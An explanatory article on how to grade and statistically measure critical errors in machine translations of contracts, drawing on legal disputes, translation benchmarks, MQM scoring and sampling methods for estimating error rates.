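Some errors are hard to grade because their severity depends on the clause. The German word *Werktage* normally includes Saturdays, whereas "business days" normally doesn't. If the buyer has ten *Werktage* to object to an invoice that arrives on a Monday, the period ends on the Friday of the following week. Ten business days end on the Monday after that. The error is critical here, because a buyer who waits until that Monday loses the right to object. Most people would call "business days" a good translation, and in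 a clause about routine progress reports the error might be minor at most.

The two names for the *Ware* are harder to classify. If the warranty clause later mentions software updates, the reader can tell that "merchandise" includes the software, and the inconsistency is minor. If nothing shows whether the software is included, the inconsistency is major. It becomes critical if the rest of the translation clearly implies the wrong answer, for instance by using "merchandise" elsewhere for hardware alone.

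If the contract requires the buyer to send notices to a particular address, a single wrong digit in that address may leave a notice without effect because it goes to the wrong place. A serious mistake in the introductory paragraphs, which describe the background to the deal, often rates only as major, because those paragraphs don't usually create duties. A court may still use them to interpret the clauses that do.

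When a reviewer is unsure how serious an error is, it makes sense to choose the higher severity level, since this usually means only one more check by a lawyer. This works only if doubt is fairly rare, because if the reviewer marks every awkward phrase as critical, the lawyer has to read the whole contract.

### Which version counts

Contracts in two languages often contain a controlling-language, or prevailing-language, clause, which names the version that counts if the two differ. A simple one might read: "The parties have signed this contract in German and English. If the versions conflict, the German version prevails."

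In the clause about the cost of returning goods, the English translation reverses the parties. If the German version prevails, the supplier still owes the buyer the money, but a buyer who believes they would have to pay may keep faulty goods. If the English version prevails, the mistake is binding and the buyer owes the money. Many legal systems let a court correct a document that fails to record what both sides agreed, but someone has to prove what they agreed.

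Without such a clause, a court may have to reconcile two versions of equal standing. For treaties, Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides a standard method, which Love and Gupta set out. Each authentic version has equal authority unless the treaty provides otherwise, and all versions are presumed to mean the same. If ordinary interpretation leaves a difference, the tribunal adopts the meaning that best reconciles the versions in light of the treaty's purpose. Contracts have no equivalent worldwide rule, so the result depends on the law that governs them. As a last resort, some courts will read ambiguous wording against the party that supplied it, so anyone who offers a machine translation as one of the signed versions has reason to be cautious.

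The controlling-language clause can differ between versions, as it did in a 1992 investment treaty between Turkey and Turkmenistan. The English text listed English and Russian as the authentic versions, while the Russian text listed Turkish, Turkmen, Russian and English. Turkmenistan wanted to rely on the Turkish version because the case depended partly on whether investors had to go to the local courts first. Three tribunals considered which versions counted, and all accepted only the English and the Russian. This clause is a good one to check first, since it affects how much an error in any other clause matters.

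A buyer who makes a machine translation for their own use and then signs only the German contract has agreed to the German text, and the translation has no legal force. Because the contract has no second version, a controlling-language clause does not help a buyer who misunderstood what they signed.

### What the translation is for

The same error can be harmless in one use of a translation and serious in another. If the buyer only wants to know whether the contract is worth pursuing, the errors that matter are those that would change that decision, such as a wrong price or a missing liability clause. Translating ten *Werktage* as ten business days probably wouldn't change it, but that error would be critical if the buyer later used the same translation to track deadlines.

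During negotiation, the buyer also needs to see what has changed between drafts. If the supplier changes one delivery date and the buyer runs the new draft through the software, it may word other clauses differently even though their German text is the same. Both wordings might be acceptable translations, but the buyer can no longer tell which differences come from the supplier. Fine distinctions also matter more at this stage. In English law, a promise to use "best endeavours" is generally more demanding than one to use "reasonable endeavours", and the parties may argue over which to include.

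If the parties are going to sign the translation, a major error should be treated like a critical one. Once they sign, an ambiguity that the buyer could have cleared up with an email becomes part of a binding document, and each side has a reason to prefer the reading that favours it.

A translation used as evidence in a court or tribunal needs a different kind of accuracy, because it should leave open whatever the original leaves open. In the $57 billion *Yukos* dispute, an arbitral tribunal and a Dutch court interpreted the same English sentence of the Energy Charter Treaty in opposite ways. A translator who resolved that ambiguity would have decided part of the case. The New York Convention also requires a party that wants to enforce a foreign arbitral award to supply a certified translation if the award is in another language.

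In *Ampal*, an arbitration against Egypt in which Love represented the claimants, the parties disputed the translation of one Arabic verb. The verb, *aqar*, appeared in board minutes that were part of the evidence on whether a company's decision counted as an act of the Egyptian state. The claimants translated it as "approved", and Egypt translated it as "acknowledged". The tribunal asked another translator, who chose "confirmed", and considered that this supported the claimants. Any of the three translations would have been adequate in a summary for a manager.

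### Disputes over translations

The closest of Love and Gupta's cases to an ordinary contract dispute is a 2018 decision of the English Commercial Court about a ship-hire contract written in Russian but governed by English law. A London maritime tribunal had declined to hear the dispute because it understood the arbitration clause to refer to a different institution, the London Court of International Arbitration. The court disagreed, holding that the meaning of such a clause depends on evidence about its translation and the usual methods of interpreting a contract. So a tribunal can misread a foreign-language clause even with professional help, and here the mistake concerned who had the power to decide the case.

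A translation error can also mislead someone before they sign anything. Bedri Selmani, a Croatian investor, brought a claim against Kosovo under its 2014 law on foreign investment. His case centered on a guarantee of equitable treatment that appeared in the English version of the law but not in the Albanian or Serbian versions. In 2022 the tribunal found that the law gave no such guarantee and rejected his claim. Although the text was a statute, Selmani was in much the same position as a buyer who relies on the English text of a contract when another version prevails.

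Ulatus claims that a much more expensive error, a mistranslation of the Spanish word *solemnidades*, added about $760 million to an arbitration award against Ecuador. The 2012 award ordered Ecuador to pay the oil company Occidental $1,769,625,000, then a record for the World Bank's arbitration centre, ICSID, according to IISD's *7th annual forum final report*. Ulatus also claims that a review committee removed the $760 million in 2015 after the error came to light.

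ICSID's *Decision on Annulment* gives a different reason for the reduction. Occidental had transferred a 40% interest in its oil contract to another company, and the committee concluded that the tribunal had no jurisdiction to award damages for that share. Páez-Salgado's *Occidental v Ecuador* reports that this was the only one of Ecuador's thirteen grounds that the committee accepted. The amounts also fit this explanation better. Forty per cent of the award is about $708 million, and Law360's *Occidental V. Ecuador* (2016) puts the reduction at "more than $700 million".

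The story has some basis. The arbitrator Brigitte Stern objected in her *Dissenting Opinion* to damages for the 40% share. Love and Gupta quote her as writing that, with correct translations, the majority's conclusions "would have been impossible to sustain". But hers was the minority view, and the translations she criticised were of Ecuadorian court judgments, not of the contract. The case is evidence that a translation can become important in a very large dispute, but not that one word cost $760 million.

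Ulatus attributes the translation in *Occidental* to people, not software, and Love and Gupta mention no translation software in any of their cases. Ulatus also says that, as of August 2026, no published ruling had depended directly on an AI translation error. Ulatus is a translation company, and its account of *Occidental* is a reason not to rely heavily on this claim. Even if the claim is true, published rulings would miss most of the cases, because many commercial disputes end in a settlement or confidential arbitration. Outside contracts, Таралеж reports that errors in automatically translated asylum applications have delayed the release of people detained in the United States.

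## How often current systems make errors in legal text

Swiss federal laws are equally binding in German, French and Italian, so researchers can test translation software by giving it one official version and comparing its output with another. *SwiLTra-Bench* (Niklaus, Merane and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 180,000 matching passages from laws, summaries of landmark court decisions (headnotes) and press releases of the Federal Supreme Court. Some of the laws also exist in English or in Romansh, Switzerland's fourth official language. The collection contains no contracts.

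Software did most of the scoring, but people with law degrees scored a sample of the translations from laws and headnotes. All of them were authors of the paper. They looked at four systems, each the leading one of its type, and gave every translation between 0 and 100 points for accuracy and completeness, with less weight on style. They had the original and the official translation in front of them, and two people scored each translation separately. The averages were:

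| System | Laws | Headnotes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general language model | 94.6 | 89.2 |
| o1, a language model that reasons before it answers | 89.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model with extra training on Swiss legal text | 85.7 | 84.9 |
| MADLAD-400-7B, a dedicated translation system | 83.8 | 71.8 |

The top average score, 94.6, is high, but it doesn't show how many passages contained a critical error. Every passage could have lost about five points for small flaws, or one passage in 18 could have scored zero while the rest were perfect. In a contract of 200 clauses, the first pattern would produce a slightly rough translation, and the second would leave eleven clauses badly wrong. The real pattern is probably somewhere between the two.

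The sample was also small. The paper gives its size as 200 translations in one place and 400 in another, so each average in the table comes from 25 or 50 translations if the four systems and two types of text had equal shares. The two scorers gave the same score in almost half of the cases, but their scores differed by 30 points or more in 8%. Their agreement was 0.56 for laws and 0.41 for headnotes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Niklaus and colleagues say that the disagreements were rarely fundamental, and suggest that headnotes leave more room for interpretation. But a gap of 30 points on one passage suggests that one lawyer saw a serious problem where the other did not.

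The software scores cover far more text but are less reliable. One scoring method uses a language model to find the errors in a translation. On the laws in the human-scored sample, this method gave Claude 88.9 and MADLAD 88.6, while the human scorers put Claude nearly eleven points ahead.

The models would probably score lower on a contract. Swiss laws and their translations are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, whereas a private supply contract would be new to them. Niklaus and colleagues also favoured shorter laws for the test to save time and money. They suspect that laws are easier to translate than headnotes because laws have a clearer structure.

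The results for different languages are more encouraging for a buyer with a German contract. The best systems got about equally good software scores translating to and from German, French and Italian. Quality was lower, sometimes much lower, when they translated into Romansh, which fewer than 50,000 people speak. It was also lower when they translated out of English, but the English texts may be part of the reason. They are themselves translations with no legal force, and the lawyers among the authors have found them less precise at times.

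### Small studies of contracts

There is much less evidence on contracts. According to Slator's *Are Large Language Models Ready for Legal Translation*, Martina Bajčić and Dejana Golenko of the University of Rijeka reviewed papers from 2021 to 2024 and found little research on language models in legal translation. The studies they did find were often small ones of contracts or patent claims.

In a larger test, *A Comparative Study of Accuracy in Human vs. AI Translation* (Altakhaineh, Alghathian and Jarrah, 2025), GPT-4 translated 20,000 words of commercial, employment and service agreements from English into Arabic. The researchers compared its output with translations by certified translators whose work Jordanian courts accept. One of the researchers, whose field is law, checked both versions sentence by sentence and judged the human translations better on every criterion.

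Some of the reported errors would matter a great deal. "Heirs and assigns" (the people who inherit a party's rights or receive them by transfer) became "heirs and guardians". The translation of a power of attorney that gave an agent "full authority" in "all legal matters" left out both "full" and "all".

Another clause said that a party that could not perform because of circumstances beyond its reasonable control was not liable for damages "resulting from such failure". Altakhaineh and colleagues point out that GPT-4 left out "reasonable". They don't mention that it also left out "resulting from such failure", which may be the worse error. Read literally, the Arabic means that if a flood stops a supplier's delivery, the supplier is not liable for any damages, even for a machine its technician broke the month before.

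Other examples are mainly about style. GPT-4 wrote that the parties "promise" to keep information secret, where the human translator used the more formal "undertake". For "breach of contract", it used an everyday expression for breaking something. A Jordanian court might object to this wording, but the parties' obligations would be the same. If we grade the study's ten main examples by legal effect, three or four are critical errors.

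The examples are illustrations, not a random sample, so we can't infer from them that three or four errors in ten are critical. Altakhaineh and colleagues also don't report how many errors they found in the 20,000 words. Their study shows that GPT-4 made critical errors in contracts, but not how many.

A second study, *Human VS. AI Translation Accuracy* (Boreiya, 2025), used newer software and much less text. It compared Arabic translations of nine clauses from English contracts by two Chinese language models, DeepSeek and Qwen Chat, with a human version. In a clause requiring an agent to compete fairly, DeepSeek wrote "agency" for "agent", which puts the duty on an institution instead of a person. Qwen Chat left the English word "herein" in an Arabic sentence. In a clause about the use of a plot of land, it also translated "occupy" with a word that suggests seizing the land by force.

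*A comparative evaluation of machine translation vs. human translation for legal texts* (Abdelaal and Al Sawi, 2025) compares ChatGPT's and Google Translate's English translations of sixteen short Arabic texts, including tenancy and sale agreements, with published human translations. ChatGPT did better than Google Translate on several of the texts. In one passage, a crime is a misdemeanour if the maximum penalty is a week in prison or a fine of one Egyptian pound. ChatGPT translated this correctly, but Google Translate called such a crime a felony "even if" the maximum is a week, and then a misdemeanour at the end of the same garbled sentence.

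Abdelaal and Al Sawi don't mention this error. They discuss whether "rule" or "principle" is the better word in that passage and conclude that both machine translations are reasonably accurate. Researchers can therefore miss a critical error even when they have the correct translation beside the faulty one.

### Mistakes that professional translators made

People also make mistakes, so software has to be compared with them. Boreiya's study contains a striking human error, although he presents it as a success. In a contract for the sale of a building, the seller warrants that the roof, plumbing and heating are in good working order, and the clause ends: "This clause shall survive closing of title." Closing is when ownership passes to the buyer. In some legal systems, many promises in a sale contract end then unless the contract provides otherwise. A warranty that "survives" closing continues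 to protect the buyer afterwards.

Both language models correctly wrote that the clause remains in force *after* the transfer of ownership, while the human translator wrote that it has legal effect *until* the transfer. A buyer who found after moving in that the heating didn't work would have a claim under the English text, but might have none under the human translation. The human translator also left out "working order" and wrote only that everything is in good condition.

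The human version came from three sworn translators, each with more than seven years of experience in legal translation. Boreiya calls it precise, and describes DeepSeek's correct version as odd and vague. He was judging partly by how natural each translation sounds and how well it fits Libyan legal style, and a translation can do well on both counts while reversing the meaning. (The software wasn't perfect either. Both models merged "property, improvements" into "property improvements", so the warranty no longer clearly covered the property itself.)

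A tenancy agreement in Abdelaal and Al Sawi's study is a similar case. Under the Arabic text, the contract ends immediately and automatically, without notice, in certain circumstances. ChatGPT and Google Translate both wrote "automatically", but the published human translation has "absolutely", which Abdelaal and Al Sawi prefer as the more precise legal term. Yet the Arabic word means "automatically", and the difference could matter to a tenant, because a lease that ends automatically requires no action from the landlord.

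These two clauses show a weakness in studies that use human translations as the standard, though they can't show how often professional translators make critical errors. If the human translator is wrong and the software is right, the software loses marks. Altakhaineh and colleagues used certified translations as their benchmark, so their study couldn't measure errors in those translations. In SwiLTra-Bench, the scorers at least had both the original text and the official translation, but they did not score the latter.

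### The case that software has caught up

In one experiment, 27 professional translators worked on translating government legal documents from English into Spanish. They translated some of the material themselves, corrected translations of it by DeepL, Google Translate and GPT-4, and evaluated the quality with a version of MQM, a scheme for marking errors by type and severity. GPT-4 scored higher overall than the other two systems. The corrected machine translations were about as good as the human ones and took significantly less time.

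These studies could support a good argument that software now equals professional translators. The human scorers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, almost 95 points out of 100 on Swiss laws, and newer models have since overtaken it and every other model the studies name. Abdelaal and Al Sawi found ChatGPT's translation of a bailiff's notice more legally precise than the published one, and saw no difference between software and human in an oath of office. Two free programs correctly translated a warranty clause that three sworn translators got wrong. According to Realtid, John Zimmerman, whose organisation has translated more than 10,000 Wikipedia articles with AI, told the BBC that skipping the human entirely had become a serious option. He considers it the right choice for many internal documents and product lists.

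For average quality, this argument is fairly convincing, at least in languages with plenty of training data. It is much weaker for critical errors.

The experiment with 27 translators found that *corrected* machine translations matched human ones in overall quality. A professional had corrected every one of those machine translations, a step that a buyer relying on the software alone would skip. Translations of equal overall quality can also differ in their number of critical errors. Suppose a scoring scheme deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A translator who makes 30 minor errors in a contract loses 30 points. Software that makes five minor errors and one critical error, reversing the liability clause, also loses 30 points, although only its translation could make the buyer lose their claim.

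The contract studies are also too small to rule out a high rate of critical errors. A system that gets 5% of clauses critically wrong would make about ten such errors in a 200-clause contract. If errors are independent, it would still have a 63% chance of translating nine clauses without a critical error.

Results also vary with the language and the direction of translation, so a good result in one case may not carry over to another. Altakhaineh and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Lijie Ding, who tested ChatGPT and four dedicated translation systems on Chinese and English legal texts. All did satisfactorily from Chinese into English, but none reached an acceptable standard from English into Chinese, and ChatGPT made more errors, and more severe ones, than the dedicated systems. Boreiya cites a comparison of five Arabic and English legal documents in which Google Translate handled legal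 terms better than ChatGPT, although ChatGPT had the higher overall quality in the Spanish experiment. For English into German, Abdelaal and Al Sawi cite a 2023 study that found many errors in legal translations by DeepL and Google. Our buyer needs German into English and probably has better software, so even that study is only a rough guide.

The rankings from WMT, an annual campaign that compares translation systems on the same texts, don't show how often systems make errors in legal text. Its general task uses material such as news and social media posts, and ranks systems by overall quality, not by critical errors.

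### What the Wikipedia figures mean

None of these studies gives a rate of critical errors per contract clause, for either software or professional translators. The percentage that looks most like one comes from Wikipedia, where Zimmerman's organisation, the Open Knowledge Association, pays people to translate articles. Software writes a draft, and the translator checks it against the original, verifies the facts and citations, and publishes the result.

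In *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), Zimmerman reports on a study of 119 articles in ten language pairs, which took place in late 2025 and covered 1,068 hours of work. It compared the drafts with the published articles:

- Translators changed 27% of the machine-written text before publication.
- Of their corrections, 74% dealt with problems that the AI had introduced, and 26% with weaknesses already present in the original article.
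- Between 5% and 6% of errors altered the meaning of the original.

Zimmerman concludes that nobody should publish such drafts without a review, which seems right. The figure of 5% or 6% is a share of the errors, not of the sentences, and he doesn't give the number of errors. If 5% of errors could alter the meaning, a system that makes 20 errors in an article would make one such error, and a system that makes 200 would make ten.

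The published percentages don't determine how many errors of meaning a translated contract will contain. In a contract of 200 clauses, a translator who changed 27% of them would change 54. If each of those clauses needed one correction, about 40 of the corrections would fix problems the AI introduced. If 5% to 6% of those problems altered the meaning, the draft would contain about two such errors. If each changed clause needed five corrections, it would contain about eleven. The percentages are also compatible with numbers outside that range.

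There are other problems with using the figure as an error rate for contracts. An altered meaning is not always a critical error. Software that places a battle in the north-east of a province instead of the north-west has altered the meaning, but without causing a financial loss. Wikipedia articles also rarely contain long exceptions or defined terms that must stay the same for forty pages. The study found large differences between models too, but Zimmerman doesn't name them, so a buyer can't look up the result for a particular system.

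The figures also cover only the corrections that translators made, and translators missed some errors. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes how Wikipedia editors began to notice errors in the association's translations. Zimmerman accepts that some articles had invented citations and that some translators had clearly not read their own output. In the most serious case, a translator added new material and cited a page on an unrelated subject. Zimmerman calls this an editorial decision that went wrong rather than a mistranslation, but adds that the AI draft made it easier to miss.

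In *Ten thousand translated articles*, Zimmerman writes that well under 1% of the articles have been flagged for such problems, and argues that systematic problems would have led to mass deletions. This is reasonable evidence against widespread invention of sources, which Wikipedia's editors look for. It is weaker evidence against altered meanings, because an editor can often spot a bad citation without knowing the original language, but has to read both versions to notice a missing "not".

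## Measuring the error rate on your own documents

An organisation that wants to know the critical error rate for its own contracts has to measure it. This isn't worth doing for a single contract, because annotators would have to check nearly every clause to learn anything useful, and by then they would have checked the contract. But suppose the buyer works for a company that signed 50 German supply contracts last year, each with about 200 clauses, and expects to sign a similar number this year. A good measurement would tell the company how far it can trust its translation software.

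### Choosing the clauses

The company first has to decide which documents the error rate should apply to, in this case this year's German supply contracts. Most of these don't exist yet, so the company has to sample last year's instead. This works as long as the suppliers, the subject matter and the governing law stay roughly the same. If the company starts buying software licences from Austrian firms, it needs a new sample.

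A random number generator should choose the clauses, because people tend to pick ones that are short or look interesting. Random selection can still miss a rare type of clause, so the company should stratify the sample, sorting the clauses by type and drawing at random within each type. If 2,000 of the 10,000 clauses are difficult ones, such as liability clauses with exceptions, a sample of 600 should contain 120 difficult clauses and 480 routine ones.

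The company could instead draw 300 difficult clauses and 300 others to learn more about the difficult ones, but it would then have to weight the results. Three critical errors, all in difficult clauses, would mean a rate of 1% for those clauses. Since they make up a fifth of all clauses, the overall rate would be 0.2%, not the 0.5% obtained by dividing three by 600.

Sampling a few clauses from every contract is better than sampling every clause from a few contracts. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) simulated different ways of allocating 900 ratings to translated news. Their rankings of translation systems were more accurate when annotators rated only three consecutive sentences per document and so covered more documents. This suggests that the company should sample 12 clauses from each of the 50 contracts. The software should still translate each contract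 as a whole, as it would in normal use, because a clause may depend on definitions elsewhere.

### Keeping the test fair

The measured error rate applies only to the system that produced the translations. The company should record the exact version of the model, the wording of the request, any glossary and all settings, and keep them unchanged. Providers sometimes replace the model behind a product without renaming the product, so a rate measured in January may not apply in June.

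The same version can also translate a clause differently each time, because many programs choose the next token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If a program draws from the probabilities in the earlier example (40%, 35% and 25% for three different verbs), two runs will choose the same verb only about 35% of the time (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25²). At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most probable token, which removes most of the variation. Some variation can remain because servers may add the same numbers in a different order, and the rounding differences can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally probable.

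To see how much variation between runs matters, the company can translate the sample several times and ask annotators to look at the clauses whose meaning changes. The error rate may be nearly the same in every run even though the errors occur in different clauses, so checking one translation of a contract doesn't show that the next one is correct. Five translations of 600 clauses also don't amount to a sample of 3,000 independent clauses, since a clause that is hard in one run is usually hard in the others.

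The test texts should be new to the model. If a contract and its translation were in the training data, as may be the case with the Swiss laws, the model may partly reproduce the memorized translation. The company's own unpublished contracts largely avoid this problem, provided nobody has pasted them into a service that trains on its users' texts. A tester who has only public contracts can swap the parties, change a deadline or remove a "not", then check whether the translation reflects the change or keeps the usual wording.

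### Marking the errors

Two people qualified to translate German contracts into English should each compare every translation with the original, without seeing the other's marks. Their qualifications matter. In 2020, crowd workers rated translations of Chinese news against a human translation, and ranked another human translation last of nine. When Freitag and colleagues had professional translators compare the same material with the original and mark errors with MQM, that translation ranked second of ten, ahead of all the machine translations.

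MQM annotators highlight the faulty words and choose from seven main types of error, including terminology, style and accuracy. Accuracy errors include mistranslations, omissions and additions. In *Framework for Translation Quality Metrics*, Prieto Ramos (2023) describes a scheme compatible with MQM that has 14 error types for translation in international institutions.

The annotators also need a written definition of each severity level. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) defines a critical error as one that makes the entire text unfit for its purpose or risks serious harm. This is too narrow for a contract, where a wrong delivery date should count as critical even if it costs only a few hundred euros, so the test based on legal effect works better.

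Once both annotators have finished, they discuss every clause that only one of them marked as critical, and a lawyer decides if they can't agree. The company should keep the original marks, because they help estimate how many errors both annotators missed. Suppose each annotator finds two critical errors, with only one in common, so that they find three between them. The second annotator found one of the first annotator's two errors, which suggests that she finds about half of all critical errors. Since she found two, the total is about four, so one is probably still missing. With such small numbers the estimate is very rough, and it will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see.

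### How MQM turns errors into a score

By default, according to Lommel and colleagues, minor, major and critical errors cost 1, 5 and 25 penalty points, as in the earlier example, and neutral changes cost nothing. An organisation can also give some types of error more weight than others. The basic score is

score = 100 × (1 − penalty points / number of words)

For legal translation, Lommel and colleagues give 99.5 as an example of a pass mark, which allows five penalty points per 1,000 words. An 8,000-word contract could therefore have 40 points and still pass. One critical error and 15 minor ones add up to exactly 40, so the translation would pass even if the critical error reversed the liability clause. In a 1,000-word contract, the same critical error alone would lower the score to 97.5, and the translation would fail. Many quality systems also fail any translation that has a critical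 error, and a company that translates contracts should adopt this rule.

Since good translations all score close to 100, Lommel and colleagues also describe a calibrated score, which stretches the scale. If the company moves the pass mark from 99.5 to 85, the same translations pass, but each penalty point per 1,000 words lowers the score by 3 points instead of 0.1. *Preliminary Stage*, an online tutorial, includes a calculator for both versions.

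The penalties are conventions that vary between schemes. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) uses 10 points for a critical error. Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level because they expected the line between critical and major errors to be highly subjective in general text. The European Parliament divides the penalty points by the number of characters instead of words. MQM scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same scheme.

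Whichever scoring scheme it uses, the company should report the number of clauses with at least one critical error separately from the score. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) describes a test in which three language models translated ancient Greek texts by the physician Galen. Two of the passages had mean quality scores of 86.7 and 89.5, yet all three models made critical errors in both.

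### How far annotators agree

Professional annotators tend to give similar average scores. Freitag and colleagues used six annotators for each language pair, and each annotator's average was within roughly 20% of the group's average for English into German and 30% for Chinese into English.

Annotators agree much less on individual passages. In *Multi-Dimensional Machine Translation Evaluation* (2024), a study of Korean, two students annotated the same 100 passages. Their scores correlated at 0.57 for fluency, 0.54 for accuracy and 0.34 for style, where 1 is perfect agreement. The lawyers who scored Swiss laws and headnotes also agreed only moderately.

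Lommel and colleagues consider such disagreement unavoidable because language is ambiguous and readers interpret it differently. They recommend samples of more than 200 sentences, in which the differences largely average out. This works for an overall score but doesn't help much with critical errors, because the sample may contain only three of them, and each one depends on how people read a single clause.

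A high percentage of agreement can also be misleading. If two annotators each mark three of the 600 clauses as containing a critical error, and all six clauses are different, they agree on 594 clauses, or 99%, but on none of the critical errors. The company should instead report how many of the critical errors both annotators found independently.

### What three errors in 600 clauses prove

If the annotators agree that three of the 600 clauses contain critical errors, the estimated rate is 0.5%. As in the earlier calculation, a contract of 200 clauses would have a 63% chance of containing at least one such clause. But three is a small number, and another sample of 600 clauses from the same contracts could easily have contained one or six.

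The company therefore needs an upper bound, the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the sample. For a one-sided 95% bound, we look for the rate at which a sample of 600 clauses would contain three or fewer errors only 5% of the time:

P(0 errors) + P(1 error) + P(2 errors) + P(3 errors) = 0.05

The answer is about 1.3%. At that rate, a 200-clause contract has about a 93% chance of containing at least one critical error. The spreadsheet formula for the rate is BETA.INV(0.95, 4, 597), where 4 is the number of faulty clauses plus one and 597 is the number of sound clauses.

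The calculation is simpler if the annotators find no errors. At a rate of p, the chance that n clauses are all free of critical errors is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The table gives the bounds for several results:

| Faulty clauses found | Upper bound if the sample is 600 clauses | Chance of at least one in a 200-clause contract at that bound | Sample needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
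|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 63% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.8% | 79% | 4,700 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 93% | 7,800 |
| 5 | 1.7% | 97% | 10,500 |

Even if you find no errors in a sample of 600 clauses, the rate of critical errors could still be high enough for most contracts to contain one. With 200 error-free clauses, the upper bound on that rate would be 1.5%.

To show that the critical error rate is below 0.1%, both annotators would have to check about 3,000 clauses and find no critical errors. At 40 words per clause, that is 120,000 words for each annotator. Even at a rate of 0.1%, each contract would still have an 18% chance of containing a critical error. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a rate of one error in about 3,900 clauses. Demonstrating that rate would take about 11,700 clauses with no critical errors, but the company has only 10,000 clauses.

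Choosing between two good systems this way is also hard. Suppose a rival system makes six critical errors in 600 clauses instead of three. If the two systems were equally good, nine errors would still split at least this unevenly about half the time. Freitag and colleagues estimated that even ranking systems reliably by average quality takes about 950 rated passages per system for English into German and about 3,700 for Chinese into English.

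### When errors cluster

These bounds assume that errors in different clauses are independent, but Lommel and colleagues point out that translation errors usually aren't. In Freitag and colleagues' English-German test, machine translations were nearly as good as human ones for some documents and clearly worse for others, and all the systems had trouble with mostly the same documents.

In the earlier example, one contract in ten is hard, the rest are easy, and the overall error rate is 0.5% per clause. If errors were independent, a sample of 600 clauses would have only a 5% chance of containing no errors. But if the company tests three whole contracts, it has a 73% chance of picking three easy ones and a 40% chance of finding no errors. If it found none, it would be far too confident in its upper bound on the error rate. With 12 clauses from each of 50 contracts, the chance of finding no errors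 is only 8%, so the simple formula is nearly right.

Statisticians correct for clustering with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of clauses from each contract. The correlation ρ is 0 if the contract a clause comes from makes no difference, and 1 if the clauses in a contract are either all right or all wrong. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent clauses that the sample is worth. In this example ρ is 0.029, and three errors in 600 clauses lead to these results:

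| Sample | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent clauses | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 clauses from each of 3 contracts | 6.8 | 89 | about 4% |
| 12 clauses from each of 50 contracts | 1.3 | 455 | about 1.5% |

(The bounds come from dividing the number of errors by the design effect as well.)

The company won't know ρ. Three errors give only a poor estimate of it and zero errors give none, so the company may have to assume a value. It could instead use the bootstrap, which *Automating Behavioral Testing in Machine Translation* (2023) uses to calculate confidence intervals. A program draws thousands of new samples from the existing one, with some items repeated and others left out, and calculates the error rate in each. The spread of these rates indicates the uncertainty. If errors cluster, the program should draw whole contracts, not single clauses. The bootstrap can't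 measure the uncertainty if the original sample has no errors, because none of the new samples will have any either.

The safest method is to count contracts instead of clauses. If annotators check n whole contracts and find no critical errors, the share of contracts with such an error is probably below about 3/n, however the errors cluster within a contract. Showing that the share is below 5% takes 59 contracts without a critical error. That is about as much text as the 11,700 clauses above, but the company no longer has to assume that clauses fail independently. It still has to assume that contracts fail independently, which would be wrong if many came from the same template.

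### Why an automatic score is not enough

Researchers often avoid this much reading by scoring translations with software. The classic method, BLEU, compares a translation with a human translation, called the reference. It calculates what share of the translation's single words also appear in the reference, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. Then it combines the four shares:

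BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The length penalty lowers the score of a translation that is shorter than the reference.

BLEU rewards wording similar to a reference translation, so it can score a wrong translation higher than a correct one. Suppose the reference is "The supplier reimburses the buyer for the cost of returning the goods". A faulty translation that swaps the two parties, "The buyer reimburses the supplier for the cost of returning the goods", contains the same 12 words. It also shares 9 of its 11 two-word sequences with the reference, 5 of its 10 three-word sequences and 4 of its 9 four-word sequences, so its BLEU score is 65 out of 100. "The supplier shall refund the buyer for the cost of sending back the goods" is correct but scores only 43. In the Korean study, the correlation between BLEU and human MQM scores was only 0.15 to 0.20.

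COMET is a learned metric, a neural network that predicts the score a human would give a translation. It takes the original, the translation and the reference as inputs, and is trained on human ratings of translations (*Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, 2023). A network like this can learn that "refund" and "reimburse" mean much the same. Freitag and colleagues found that metrics based on such networks could outperform crowd workers. But COMET gives a single score with no indication of how uncertain it is. *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation* (2021) proposes running several versions of the network and using the spread of their scores to measure uncertainty.

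An average score can hide a serious error even when the metric detects it. Suppose that 199 clauses score 90 and the metric correctly gives zero to the one clause whose translation reverses an obligation. The contract's average falls from 90 to 89.55. A stylistic improvement worth half a point in each of the other clauses would more than offset this. Radunovic (2026), in *A Two-Track Evaluation of LLM and NMT Translation for Regulated Pension Communication*, gives the same warning about pension letters, where one mistranslated paragraph can invalidate a document with a good average score.

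### Language models as graders

A language model can list errors as a human annotator would. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025) describes a widely used method called GEMBA-MQM, which gives the model instructions for marking errors and three worked examples. The company could use a method like this to check all 10,000 clauses for much less than it would pay two annotators.

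On Swiss legal texts, such graders agreed only moderately with experts. Niklaus and colleagues compared several with their expert scorers, after removing the 8% of passages on which the two scorers differed most. The best grader combined the scores of two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and correlated at 0.53 with the experts. XCOMET, a later version of COMET that also marks errors, reached 0.48, while two older metrics were below 0.2. GEMBA-MQM did worse than XCOMET. It scored o1 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both laws and headnotes, whereas the experts preferred Claude on both. Graders did better when told to deduct points for each error, as the experts did, than when asked for an overall score.

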